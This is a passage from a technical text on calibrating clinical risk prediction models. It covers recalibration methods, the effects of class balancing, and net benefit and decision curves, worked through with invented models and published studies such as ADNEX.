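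A small sample is often enough to recalibrate a model. With 250 local patients and 50 events, the 95% interval for B's shift is about −1.59 to −0.91. The new predicted risk for the high-risk group would then be between 32% and 48%, much nearer to the event rate of 42.5% than the original 70%.

*Logistic recalibration* uses both numbers from the calibration-slope equation, so the new log-odds are a + β × the original log-odds. It assumes the predictors have the right effects relative to each other and scales them all by the same factor, so it suits an overfitted model. Machine learning researchers call almost the same method Platt scaling. For B, a is −1.30 and β is 1.18, and the new risks match the event rates in both groups exactly, because two numbers are enough to fit two rates. Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order if β is positive. If β is negative, as it would be for B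 with its labels swapped, the evaluator should look for a programming error before recalibrating.

Shifting the intercept alone cuts the miscalibration term of B's log score from 0.121 to 0.002. Estimating the slope as well would remove the last 0.002, but with n patients the error in that estimate would add 1/(2n) on average, so it helps only with more than about 250 patients. The slope matters more for some other models. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* states that an intercept shift will typically be insufficient if the developers had a small sample, because the model is probably overfitted.

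Neural network practitioners often use *temperature scaling*, which estimates β but leaves out the intercept a. This can't repair B, because multiplying the log-odds by a positive number moves risks towards or away from 50% but never across it, so B's 70% would stay above 50%. *Rethinking Early Stopping*, by Berta and colleagues, notes that imbalanced data call for an intercept too, and most clinical outcomes are imbalanced.

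### Curves, bins and refitting

Isotonic regression can correct a calibration curve of any rising shape, but it creates ties. In the example with six patients, it gave the three with predicted risks of 10%, 20% and 30% the same new risk of 33%. The AUC in those six patients rose from 0.78 to 0.89 because some wrongly ordered pairs became ties. In new patients, the ties usually lower the AUC slightly, because the original order within a merged group often contained some information. The loss is usually small because isotonic regression preserves the convex hull of the ROC curve (the curve with its dents filled in), a result for which Berta and colleagues cite their earlier proof.

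The extremes are a bigger problem. Isotonic regression gives a risk of 0% to everybody ranked below the lowest-ranked patient who had the event. If one new patient with a recalibrated risk of 0% has the event, the log score is infinite.

Smoothed isotonic regression takes the point at the median prediction in each step and joins these points with straight lines. The three tied patients then get 11%, 33% and 47%, which restores their original order.

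Histogram binning gives each patient the event rate of their bin as a predicted risk. Each bin needs many patients, because with 50 patients and an event rate of 20%, the 95% interval for that rate is about 9% to 31%. The loss of discrimination depends on where the bins fall. If a calibrated model's risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, ten equal-width bins lose only 1% of the resolution. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 10%, the same bins put all the patients in one bin, and the resolution drops to zero.

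Refitting keeps the same predictors but estimates every coefficient again, so the ranking of patients by risk can change and discrimination can improve or deteriorate. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* recommends considering it when the predictors have different effects in the new patients, because simple adjustments work poorly in that case. But refitting needs far more data than recalibration. With 500 local patients, estimation error worsens the log score by about 0.015 when refitting 15 coefficients, compared with 0.002 for logistic recalibration. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data to do as well.

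| Method | Estimated from local data | Order of patients | AUC | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | 1 number | Same | Same | Same |
| Logistic recalibration | 2 numbers | Same if the slope is positive | Same | Same |
| Isotonic regression | A rate for each step | Some ties | Usually slightly lower | Usually slightly lower |
| Smoothed isotonic regression | A rate for each step | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
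| Histogram binning | A rate for each bin | Everyone in a bin ties | Usually lower | Lower, sometimes by a lot |
| Refitting | Every coefficient | Can change | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |

A closed testing procedure can choose between four of the options: no change, an intercept shift, logistic recalibration and refitting. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* explains that the procedure compares each updated model with the original in a series of likelihood ratio tests, and selects refitting only if there is enough evidence that the coefficients differ. Such evidence doesn't guarantee a useful gain. In the multinomial case study, the procedure selected refitting, but the updated versions differed little in discrimination or calibration.

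If none of these methods makes the model discriminate well enough, it needs new predictors. *Developing clinical prediction models* calls adding them "extension". It also says that updating methods work for machine learning models, although they have mostly been described for regression.

### Recalibrating ADNEX

ADNEX's predicted risks were too low in the 894 women, with a calibration intercept of 0.81. The slope was 0.93 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of the risks was about right. Van Calster and colleagues used logistic recalibration, though shifting the intercept alone would probably have worked nearly as well.

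| Measure | Proper? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Yes | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Yes | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | Yes | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | Yes | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Integrated calibration index | Yes | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Brier score | Yes | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Log score | Yes | 0.414 | 0.377 |
| Net benefit at 10% | Yes | 0.443 | 0.444 |
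| Accuracy at 10% | No | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 at 10% | No | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Sensitivity at 10% | No | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity at 10% | No | 0.643 | 0.415 |

(The log scores here are the published log-likelihoods of −370 and −337 divided by the number of women. The paper prints the total log loss after recalibration as 377, which lies outside its own interval of 307 to 368 and must be a misprint for 337.)

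No proper measure got worse. Fitting the adjustment to the same women automatically made the intercept, slope and observed-to-expected ratio perfect, but it exaggerated the improvement in the log score only slightly. With two numbers estimated from 894 women, the expected log score in new women would be about 2/894 = 0.002 worse, which is small compared with the improvement of 0.037.

An intercept of 0.81 multiplies the odds by 2.2, so a predicted risk of 5% becomes about 11%. This raised the number of women at or above the 10% threshold, where surgeons would consider the more extensive operation, from 578 to 696. Of the 118 women who crossed it, 13 had a malignant tumour and 105 a benign one. Accuracy fell because this added 13 correct classifications and 105 errors. But 13 out of 118 is 11%, so these women did belong just above a 10% threshold.

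F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of high-risk women who have a malignant tumour, fell for the same reason. The mean absolute difference between prediction and outcome is also improper, but it moved in the right direction, from 0.243 to 0.237.

Recalibration improved the Brier score by 11% but hardly changed net benefit at the 10% threshold. A large improvement in calibration may therefore make little difference to a particular decision.

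### A repair that destroys discrimination

Logistic recalibration couldn't damage ADNEX's ranking, but histogram binning can make a model's ranking worse, as it did for the seven image classifiers in *Calibration in Context*. In 2022 Gupta and Ramdas recommended binning each class separately, without rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100%, and judged the method by calibration error alone. Johannes Resin took their predictions for CIFAR-10, a public collection of images, and compared binning with isotonic regression. All the scores below are multiplied by 100, and the uncertainty term is 9.

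| Method | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 8.282 | 0.781 | 95.1% |
| Histogram binning | 0.009 | 7.177 | 1.832 | 89.0% |
| Histogram binning, normalised | 0.070 | 7.833 | 1.237 | 89.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.027 | 8.248 | 0.779 | 95.0% |
| Isotonic regression, normalised | 0.047 | 8.277 | 0.770 | 95.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.051 | 8.282 | 0.769 | 95.0% |
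| Smoothed isotonic regression, normalised | 0.047 | 8.283 | 0.764 | 95.0% |

Binning without normalisation reduced miscalibration by 0.054 but reduced resolution by 1.105, about twenty times as much. The plain isotonic fit also lost enough resolution to roughly cancel its gain in calibration, but smoothing avoided that loss.

The damage was worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Binning without normalisation cut miscalibration from 0.039 to 0.003, but the share of pictures classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

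Rare classes help to explain this, and the same thing could happen with a rare disease. Suppose 1% of patients have the disease and a model identifies them almost perfectly. An evaluator sorts the patients into 15 bins of equal size and replaces each patient's predicted risk with the disease rate in their bin. The top bin contains 6.7% of all patients, so at most 15% of the patients in it can have the disease. Patients whom the model had correctly put near 100% are now assigned a risk of 15%, the same as the healthy patients in their bin. The new risks are calibrated, but about 86% of the resolution is lost.

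The best method in the table improved the Brier score only from 0.781 to 0.764. These classifiers had little miscalibration, so even a perfect repair would have improved the score by only 0.063. An evaluator can check the largest possible improvement before choosing a method.

### Where recalibration mattered more than the model

Clinical models often have more to gain. *Cite What You Explore* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested a system that predicts, at hospital discharge, whether any of eight diseases will first appear in a patient's records within 30, 90 or 365 days. A language model searches a large network of medical facts for evidence relevant to the patient, and a separate neural network estimates the risk from this evidence and the patient's diagnosis codes. The paper compared this system with a simpler model that uses only the codes, on two sets of hospital records,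 MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

| Brier score | MIMIC-III, raw | MIMIC-III, recalibrated | MIMIC-IV, raw | MIMIC-IV, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes only | 0.0260 | 0.0223 | 0.0427 | 0.0366 |
| Full language-model system | 0.0238 | 0.0209 | 0.0381 | 0.0344 |

On both datasets, the codes-only model's raw scores were worse than those from predicting each disease's prevalence. The full system's scores were also close to those from predicting prevalence. The event rates in MIMIC-III imply that predicting prevalence would score at most 0.0235, slightly better than the full system's 0.0238, even though the system had an AUC of 0.82. The system's predicted risks there were wrong by 2.7 percentage points on average, more than the average event rate of 2.4%.

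Chen and colleagues then fitted an increasing function to the validation data, a tenth of the records, and applied it unchanged to the test data. The average error in MIMIC-III fell from 2.7 to 0.6 percentage points. The recalibrated codes-only model beat the uncorrected language-model system on both datasets, so correcting the probabilities helped more than searching for evidence. When both were recalibrated, the language-model system was again better because it discriminates better.

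Conditions were favourable for repairing calibration because the validation and test patients came from the same source and there were thousands of admissions to learn from. Chen and colleagues say the raw scores need local recalibration.

### Balancing the training data

Developers sometimes cause the miscalibration themselves by deliberately balancing the training data. If only 4% of patients have a disease, a model may never predict a risk above 50%, so the default cut-off of 50% would classify every patient as disease-free. Many developers respond by training on equal numbers of patients with and without the disease. They can discard patients without it (undersampling), duplicate patients with it (oversampling), or create artificial patients by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE).

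The model then learns from a population in which half the patients have the event. If it otherwise learns correctly, its odds are too high by a factor of (1 − d)/d, where d is the true prevalence. At a prevalence of 4%, the factor is 24, so a patient with a true risk of 4% gets a prediction of 50%. The calibration intercept should be about −ln 24 = −3.18.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested the three methods on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, and its results fit this arithmetic closely. For undiagnosed diabetes (prevalence 4.0%), a tree-based model had an intercept of −3.27 after oversampling and −3.42 after undersampling. For coronary artery disease (prevalence 11.1%), the formula gives −2.08, and the logistic regression had an intercept of −2.08 after oversampling and −2.12 after undersampling.

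Oversampling and undersampling brought almost no improvement in discrimination. The tree-based diabetes model had an AUC of 0.83 with or without them, but its Brier score rose from 0.027 on the original data to 0.162 with oversampling and 0.184 with undersampling. Predicting 4% for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.038. Across all the datasets, the typical change in AUC was between −0.01 and −0.002. One exception was low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

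Balancing the classes increases the number of patients with the event who are identified at a cut-off of 50%. Lowering the cut-off does the same without changing the predicted probabilities, as van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) showed for logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*.

It is less clear whether recalibration can undo the damage from resampling. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always undo it. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) reports that a single step of Platt scaling or isotonic regression eliminated the damage in two kinds of tree-based model on five public datasets, while lowering AUC by only 0.002.

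The two results are compatible if balancing can both shift the odds and keep the model from learning useful information. Recalibration can correct the shift, and subtracting ln((1 − d)/d) from the log-odds is enough if balancing caused no other damage, but recalibration can't recover information that the model never learned. Undersampling throws away most of the data when the event is very rare. In Liu's most imbalanced dataset, with 70 cases of the common class for each rare one, undersampling raised the expected calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu found that the subtraction repairs undersampling but not SMOTE, because SMOTE also changes the distribution of characteristics among patients with the event. In the diabetes data of Andersen and colleagues, SMOTE cut the AUC of one model from 0.84 to 0.73, and no increasing function of its predictions could restore the lost AUC.

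Training on the original data is safest, but developers may not notice miscalibration if they don't. None of the 71 empirical studies reviewed in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reported a calibration measure.

### Refine, then calibrate

Even on the original data, the usual way of training can lose discrimination to gain calibration that recalibrating afterward would have provided. Neural networks learn by passing through the training data many times, and developers typically stop when the log score on separate validation data is best. Berta and colleagues observed that miscalibration and refinement loss reach their minimums at different times, so stopping at the best total score is a compromise between the two.

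The following invented numbers show the effect:

| | Miscalibration | Refinement loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 passes | 0.010 | 0.130 | 0.140 |
| After 20 passes | 0.025 | 0.122 | 0.147 |

The usual rule picks the model after 10 passes, and perfect recalibration brings its score to 0.130. The model after 20 passes scores worse before recalibration but would reach 0.122 after it. This happens because a network that already separates the training patients almost perfectly can still improve its training score by making its predictions more extreme. It becomes overconfident about new patients while it is still getting better at telling them apart.

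Berta and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating after every training pass, stopping when the *recalibrated* validation score is best, and then recalibrating the chosen model. Temperature scaling makes this quick. The idea also applies to models that don't train in passes. For a simplified form of logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, the researchers prove that different penalties minimise the two losses.

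The rule was tested on image classifiers and on tabular data, which is closer to most clinical prediction. It improved the final log score on most of the 65 tables with at least 10,000 rows. The results were noisier and less clear on small datasets, where the same validation data must be used for stopping, tuning and recalibration. Many clinical datasets are small, so a developer with a few hundred events shouldn't count on a gain.

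Jiang and colleagues instead optimised calibration and discrimination together by adding a squared-error penalty to a support vector machine, a classifier that normally learns only where to draw the line between two groups. On three breast cancer datasets, their model was better calibrated than an ordinary support vector machine, and its AUC was significantly higher on one. Joint training is attractive when there are no spare patients for a separate recalibration. But the evidence for better calibration is weak because it comes from the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. A developer who does have spare patients can train only for discrimination and recalibrate afterwards.

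### Should discrimination come first?

The same reasoning suggests choosing the finished model that discriminates best and then recalibrating it. Recalibrating means estimating one or two numbers, whereas improving discrimination requires new predictors or a new model.

The case looks strong for models A and B. Suppose a hospital estimates the event rates of B's two groups from only 50 local patients, about 10 of whom have the event. Estimation error raises B's expected Brier score from the ideal 0.126 to about 0.132, which is still well below A's 0.150.

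But the argument depends on several conditions. The hospital must have outcomes for its own patients. Without them, B's score stays at 0.170 and A is the better choice. For a model that predicts heart attacks over ten years, those outcomes take ten years to collect. The hospital also needs more events if B's advantage after recalibration is smaller. If the recalibrated B were better than A by 0.001 instead of 0.024, the hospital would need nearly 300 patients to break even. The population must be stable too, since a correction fitted to last year's patients may be wrong for next year's. And a recalibrated model can still be wrong for older or younger patients if age has a different effect locally.

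On a stricter view, a model with poor or unknown calibration hasn't been validated at all, however good its AUC. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration a crucial aspect of validation, and add that miscalibration is often a sign that evaluators need to understand the setting better. B predicted twice as many events as were recorded. Its risks may be too high, or the hospital's records may miss half the events. In the second case, recalibration would halve risks that were correct, and the new calibration curve would look perfect.

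A repair also creates a new model that nobody has tested. *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* says every recalibrated or revised model needs further external validation in unseen patients. By that standard, the data from the 894 women provided an external test of the original ADNEX, which revealed its miscalibration, but not of the recalibrated version.

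The discrimination-first argument is convincing as advice on which model to invest in, but it doesn't justify using B before it is repaired, or assuming that somebody will repair it. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into use. Developers had assessed calibration for 32% of them, and only 27% had undergone external validation. Most of these models had no published evidence showing whether they needed repair.

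## Weighing the two by their effect on treatment decisions

A has a better Brier score than the unrepaired B but a worse AUC. A doctor choosing between them needs to know which one leads to better treatment, and that depends on how high a patient's risk must be before the doctor would treat.

### From harms to a threshold

Suppose a patient has a true risk q of the event. If the patient has the event, treatment brings a gain of G compared with no treatment. If not, treatment does harm H, for example through side effects or cost. On average, treating is worth

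qG − (1 − q)H,

which is positive when q/(1 − q) is greater than H/G. The decision threshold t is the risk at which treating and not treating are equally good, so

t ÷ (1 − t) = H ÷ G, or t = H ÷ (G + H).

The usual threshold for the more extensive ovarian surgery is a 10% risk of malignancy, or odds of 1 to 9. A surgeon who uses it considers the gain from operating on a malignant tumour nine times as large as the harm of operating on a benign one, and so accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. When Van Calster and colleagues discussed the threshold with clinicians from different countries, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon would accept up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one at 5%, but only 1.5 at 40%.

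Some evaluators instead pick the threshold that maximizes a statistic such as the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This gives sensitivity and specificity equal importance and, for a calibrated model, puts the threshold at the prevalence. For ADNEX the threshold would be 49%, and using it would mean treating a missed cancer as about as bad as one unnecessary operation.

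The derivation uses true risks, but the doctor compares the *predicted* risk with the threshold. If a model predicts a 12% risk for women whose event rate is 6%, a surgeon with a 10% threshold will perform extensive surgery on women who, by the surgeon's own values, shouldn't have it. If the model predicts 9%, it still overestimates their risk, but the surgeon makes the right decision.

### Net benefit

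Net benefit adds up the results of these decisions. It counts the patients with the event whom the doctor treats (true positives), subtracts the treated patients without it (false positives) at the exchange rate set by the threshold, and divides by the number of patients n:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t/(1 − t).

Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a net benefit of (d − t)/(1 − t), where d is the prevalence and t is the threshold. This net benefit is positive for thresholds below the prevalence and negative for thresholds above it. A model is useful at a given threshold if it beats both of these default strategies, and harmful if it does worse than either.

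At the 10% threshold, ADNEX put 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones in the high-risk group. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443. Extensive surgery for all 894 women would have a net benefit of 0.428, so ADNEX adds 0.014, a small but worthwhile gain. It spared 296 women with benign tumours extensive surgery and missed 20 malignant tumours. This threshold counts one missed malignant tumour as equal to nine unnecessary extensive operations, so the 20 misses cancel out 180 of the spared operations. That leaves 116, or 13 for every 100 women.

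The same arithmetic explains why recalibration raised ADNEX's net benefit only from 0.443 to 0.444. Recalibration moved 13 women with malignant tumours and 105 with benign ones above the threshold, and the 105 unnecessary operations offset 11.7 of the 13 gains.

### Models A and B

Here is the net benefit of each of the two invented models if the doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold. Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0.

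| Threshold | Treat everyone | A | B | B recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.059 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.129 |
| 25% | −0.067 | 0.033 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| 50% | −0.600 | 0 | −0.060 | 0 |

At a threshold of 15%, B's overestimation makes it useless. Both of its predictions, 20% and 70%, are above the threshold, so the doctor treats all 1,000 patients, which the doctor could do without a model. A at least spares the 500 patients at 10% from treatment.

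At a treatment threshold of 25%, B is nearly three times as good as A, and recalibrating B makes no difference. B predicts 20% for patients whose true risk is 5%, and 70% for patients whose true risk is 42.5%. These errors are large, but each prediction is on the same side of the threshold as the true risk, so the doctor treats the same 400 patients with or without recalibration.

At a treatment threshold of 50%, using B is harmful. The doctor treats 400 patients because B predicts a 70% risk for them, but only 170 of them have the event. At this threshold, an unnecessary treatment does as much harm as a necessary one does good, so the 230 unnecessary treatments outweigh the 170 necessary ones. A never predicts a risk above 30%, so the doctor treats nobody and does no harm.

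A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The curves for A and the unrepaired B cross twice. A is better for thresholds between 10% and 20% and between 42.5% and 70%, and B is better from 20% to 42.5%. Below 10% and above 70%, both models lead to the same treatment. Which model a clinic should use therefore can't be settled by a single score for each model, such as the Brier score, which averages over all thresholds.

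### Two event rates to check

Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, rewrites net benefit in a way that makes such results easier to understand. If s is the share of patients treated, then

net benefit = s/(1 − t) × (event rate among the treated − t),

and the advantage over treating everyone is

(1 − s)/(1 − t) × (t − event rate among the untreated).

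A model therefore beats treating no one exactly when the event rate among the treated is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the untreated is below it. At a 50% threshold, B does worse than treating no one, because the event rate among the treated is 42.5%. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX beats both alternatives, because the event rate is 72% among the treated and 6% among the untreated. A clinician can check these two rates without knowing about net benefit.

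Hoessly also splits net benefit into an enrichment term, which depends on how far the average prediction among the treated exceeds the threshold, and a calibration term, which depends on how far their event rate exceeds that average prediction. For B at a threshold of 50%, the terms are 0.16 and −0.22, which sum to −0.06. The calibration term doesn't measure what recalibration would gain, even though the split resembles that of the Brier score. At 25%, B's calibration term is −0.147, yet recalibration wouldn't change a single decision.

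*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives a better way to measure the possible gain. For each threshold t, the evaluator tries every possible cut-off on the model's predictions, keeps the exchange rate fixed at t/(1 − t), and plots the highest net benefit found. Millard and colleagues call this the upper envelope decision curve. For B, it is the curve of the recalibrated model, and it lies above B's original curve by 0.071 at a threshold of 15%, zero at 25% and 0.060 at 50%. Recalibrating B is therefore urgent for a clinic that treats at 15%, but a clinic that treats at 25% gains nothing from it unless patients will also see the numbers. With real data the envelope is somewhat too high, because the evaluator picks the best cut-offs using the same outcomes that are used to measure the benefit.

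### Which miscalibration does harm

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, systematically studied when miscalibration makes a model harmful. They simulated populations of 500,000 patients with an event rate of 1%, 20% or 70%. The single predictor had a higher average in patients with the event, and they varied the difference to obtain AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998. They calculated each patient's true risk, then distorted the risks by changing the calibration intercept or slope.

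| Error in the predicted risks | Thresholds where harm occurred | Strategy that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Some above the event rate | Treating no one |
| Too low | Some below the event rate | Treating everyone |
| Too extreme | Some on both sides | Everyone below the event rate, no one above it |
| Too modest (too close to the event rate) | None | Neither |

This pattern arises because the distortions keep the patients in order, so the doctor in effect uses the wrong cut-off on the true risks. If the predicted risks are too high, a doctor with a threshold of 50% might treat everyone with a true risk above 30%. The doctor correctly leaves patients with lower risks untreated, so the model beats treating everyone. When the threshold is below the event rate, treating everyone is the better default, so a model that beats it can't be harmful. Harm is possible only when the threshold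 is above the event rate, where the better default is to treat no one and the model may treat too many patients with true risks between 30% and 50%. The same argument applies in reverse when the predicted risks are too low.

Risks that are too modest are wrong in the safe direction on both sides. Above the event rate they are too low, so the doctor treats only patients whose true risk exceeds the threshold, which beats treating no one. Below the event rate they are too high, so the doctor leaves out only patients whose true risk is under the threshold, which beats treating everyone. The model misses chances to improve on the better default, but it doesn't do worse. (This is exact only if the risks change from too high to too low at the event rate itself. In the simulations they did so close to it.)

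B fits the pattern, since it overestimates and is harmful at thresholds between 42.5% and 70%, which are above the event rate of 20%. ADNEX underestimated and surgeons' thresholds are below the prevalence of 49%, so it was at risk of the opposite failure, but its good discrimination protected it. In the simulations, harm was less common when the AUC was higher or the threshold was closer to the event rate. Good discrimination doesn't always protect a model, though. If ADNEX's risks were divided by 100, its AUC would still be 0.91, but at a threshold of 10% no woman would get the extensive operation. The net benefit would then be 0, compared with 0.428 from operating extensively on everyone.

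Miscalibration always reduced net benefit in the simulations, but B's miscalibration did not reduce it at a threshold of 25%. The results differ because B makes only two predictions, 50 percentage points apart, whereas most clinical models give some patients a risk close to any threshold. Even a small error in those models therefore changes the treatment of a few patients.

Van Calster and Vickers also compared a calibrated model with an extended version that used an additional marker. The marker raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79, but when the extended model was miscalibrated, its net benefit was lower than the original's at some thresholds. Such miscalibration could occur if two laboratories' readings for the same patient differ by 20%. By contrast, testing an old model as published against an extended model fitted to the new data makes the marker look more valuable than it is, because only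 the old model is miscalibrated.

### Harm in real patients

For their case study, Van Calster and Vickers built a model on 150 patients in Norway and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. The patients were men who had had chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread, and the model predicts whether only benign tissue is left. Surgeons often remove lymph nodes after the chemotherapy in case they still contain tumour, but the operation is pointless if the remaining tissue is benign.

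The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope in Indiana was 0.53, so the predictions were much too extreme. Benign tissue was also about half as common there, at 27% of patients compared with 52%. At thresholds up to 15%, using the model was worse than assuming that everyone had benign tissue, and between 65% and 90%, it was worse than assuming that no one did.

The higher range is more worrying because the model predicts *benign* tissue, so acting on a positive prediction means leaving the nodes in place. A surgeon would presumably want to be quite sure before doing that. Using a threshold of 80%, for example, means judging that leaving a tumour behind is four times as bad as an unnecessary operation. At that threshold the model did worse than operating on everybody, even though its AUC of 0.77 looks respectable. After recalibration it was no longer harmful at any threshold,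 but this test used the same Indiana patients as the recalibration.

Two published validations show the same pattern. In British general practice, where 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed cardiovascular disease, a version of the Framingham score overestimated the ten-year risk and was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher. In a group of men referred for prostate biopsy, 40.7% of whom had cancer, one model underestimated low risks and was harmful at some thresholds below 40.7%, while another overestimated high risks and was harmful at some thresholds above it.

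### Why a calibrated model does no harm on average

In their 2016 paper on the four levels of calibration, Van Calster and colleagues proved that a moderately calibrated model can't be harmful at any threshold. Hoessly gives a shorter version of the proof using the two event rates above.

The treated patients all have predicted risks of at least t. Because the model is calibrated, their event rate equals the average of those predictions, so it is also at least t. The model is therefore at least as good as treating no one. The untreated patients all have predicted risks below t, so their event rate is below t too, and the model is at least as good as treating everyone.

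Weak calibration, where only the intercept and slope are right, gives no such guarantee. The invented model from earlier was weakly calibrated, yet it predicted 20% for 250 patients whose event rate was 30%. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 25% would leave these patients untreated when they should be treated. At that threshold, the model's net benefit is 0.317, which is lower than the 0.333 from treating everyone.

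The guarantee is about expected results. In a small sample, even a perfectly calibrated model can fall below one of the default strategies by chance. It also covers the whole population and not each group within it. Hoessly's example has 50 men, 50 women and a threshold of 50%:

| Predicted risk | Men | Men's true risk | Women | Women's true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 40% | 40 | 90% |
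| 20% | 40 | 10% | 10 | 60% |

For the two sexes together, the event rates are exactly 80% and 20%, so the model is calibrated and does no harm overall. But the ten men it selects for treatment have a risk of only 40%, so treating no men would be better. The ten women it leaves out have a risk of 60%, so treating all women would be better. This grouping loss affects treatment decisions, and separate calibration curves for men and women would reveal it.

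Calibration isn't necessary for avoiding harm, either. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 80% for half the patients and 20% for the other half, but their true risks are 90% and 10%. The model is miscalibrated but does no harm at any threshold. Its predictions are too close to the average risk, which is the only kind of error that did no harm in the simulations.

### When one model is better for every doctor

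The recalibrated B is never worse than A, which is also calibrated, because B's predictions can be made to imitate A's by adding randomness, as shown earlier. The no-harm proof doesn't cover this comparison, since it only compares a model with the two default strategies. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) calls a calibrated forecaster "at least as refined" as another if its predictions can imitate the other's in this way. Anyone who can consult only one of the two should then prefer the more refined one, whatever decision they face and whatever their values.

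Net benefit shows how this works. In a calibrated model, the event rate among the treated equals their average prediction, so the formula becomes

net benefit = average over all patients of max(p − t, 0) ÷ (1 − t).

For a fixed threshold t, this function of p is flat up to t and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex (it never bends downwards). *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) includes a theorem that the more refined of two calibrated forecasters has at least as high an average for every continuous convex function of its predictions. The more refined model therefore has at least as high a net benefit at every threshold.

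DeGroot and Fienberg also give a test of refinement that needs only a few sums. For each risk that either model predicts, they calculate how far each model's predictions fall below it on average across patients, counting predictions above it as zero. The more refined model must have at least as large an average shortfall at every one of these risks.

| Risk | Shortfall, A | Shortfall, B recalibrated |
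|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.030 |
| 30% | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 42.5% | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The recalibrated B passes the test. Dividing the shortfall by 1 − t also gives the model's advantage over treating everyone at that threshold, so the test amounts to comparing the two decision curves at four points.

In many pairs of models, neither passes the test against the other. Model C, which finds 40 patients who are certain to have the event and assigns everyone else a risk of 16.7%, has a net benefit of 0.059 at a threshold of 15%, 0.040 at 25% and 0.040 at 50%. The recalibrated B is better at the first two thresholds and C is better at the third, so neither is more refined. The choice between them depends on the treatment, even though both are perfectly calibrated. The ordering also doesn't apply to B before recalibration, because the theorem requires both models to be calibrated.

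A may still be useful to someone who has B. DeGroot notes that a less refined expert's opinion is often useful in addition to a more refined one's, and gives an example in which two imprecise experts together make perfect predictions. If A uses a predictor that B lacks, a model that combines them may be better than either.

### What if doctors disagree about the threshold?

A common objection to net benefit is that nobody knows the right threshold. The weight of a missed cancer or an unnecessary operation can differ between patients, clinicians and health systems. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold isn't based on the real harms and benefits of a specific treatment.

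The evaluator doesn't need one agreed threshold, though, only a range that covers the reasonable views. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default strategies at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so the disagreement among clinicians didn't affect the conclusion. For the invented models, a dispute over whether the threshold should be 25% or 40% doesn't affect the choice, because B is better throughout that range. A dispute over 15% or 25% does, because the curves of A and B before recalibration cross at 20%, but recalibrating B resolves it.

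The threshold also determines which errors patients should worry about. Van Calster and Vickers describe a patient who would forgo further tests only if the risk of cancer were very low. Underestimating the risk would harm this patient most. Someone who strongly wants to avoid treatment has a high threshold and more to fear from an overestimate.

Researchers disagree about whether to report confidence intervals for net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues think that intervals and p-values for clinical utility contradict the principles of decision analysis, while Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty, for example with bootstrap bands. A hospital that must choose today should pick the option with the highest expected net benefit, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. But if the hospital can wait, knowing the uncertainty helps it decide whether to collect more data first.

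The published 95% interval for ADNEX's net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.411 to 0.475, which includes 0.428, the net benefit of operating extensively on everyone. But most of that width comes from chance variation in the number of malignant tumours, which affects both strategies alike. A rough interval for the difference between the strategies is 0.004 to 0.025. This excludes zero, so the evidence that ADNEX helps is stronger than the published interval makes it appear.

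### Limited capacity

Choosing a threshold by weighing harms and benefits assumes that the clinic can treat everyone above it. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes an early-warning system that one hospital group was considering. Patients whose risk score exceeds a threshold go on a watch list, but the physician assistant who monitors the list can follow only a limited number of patients per shift, including those already in treatment. Such limits may be typical. In tests on three datasets, *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) found that capacity, not the preferred balance of errors, determined the threshold in 73% to 90% of the configurations.

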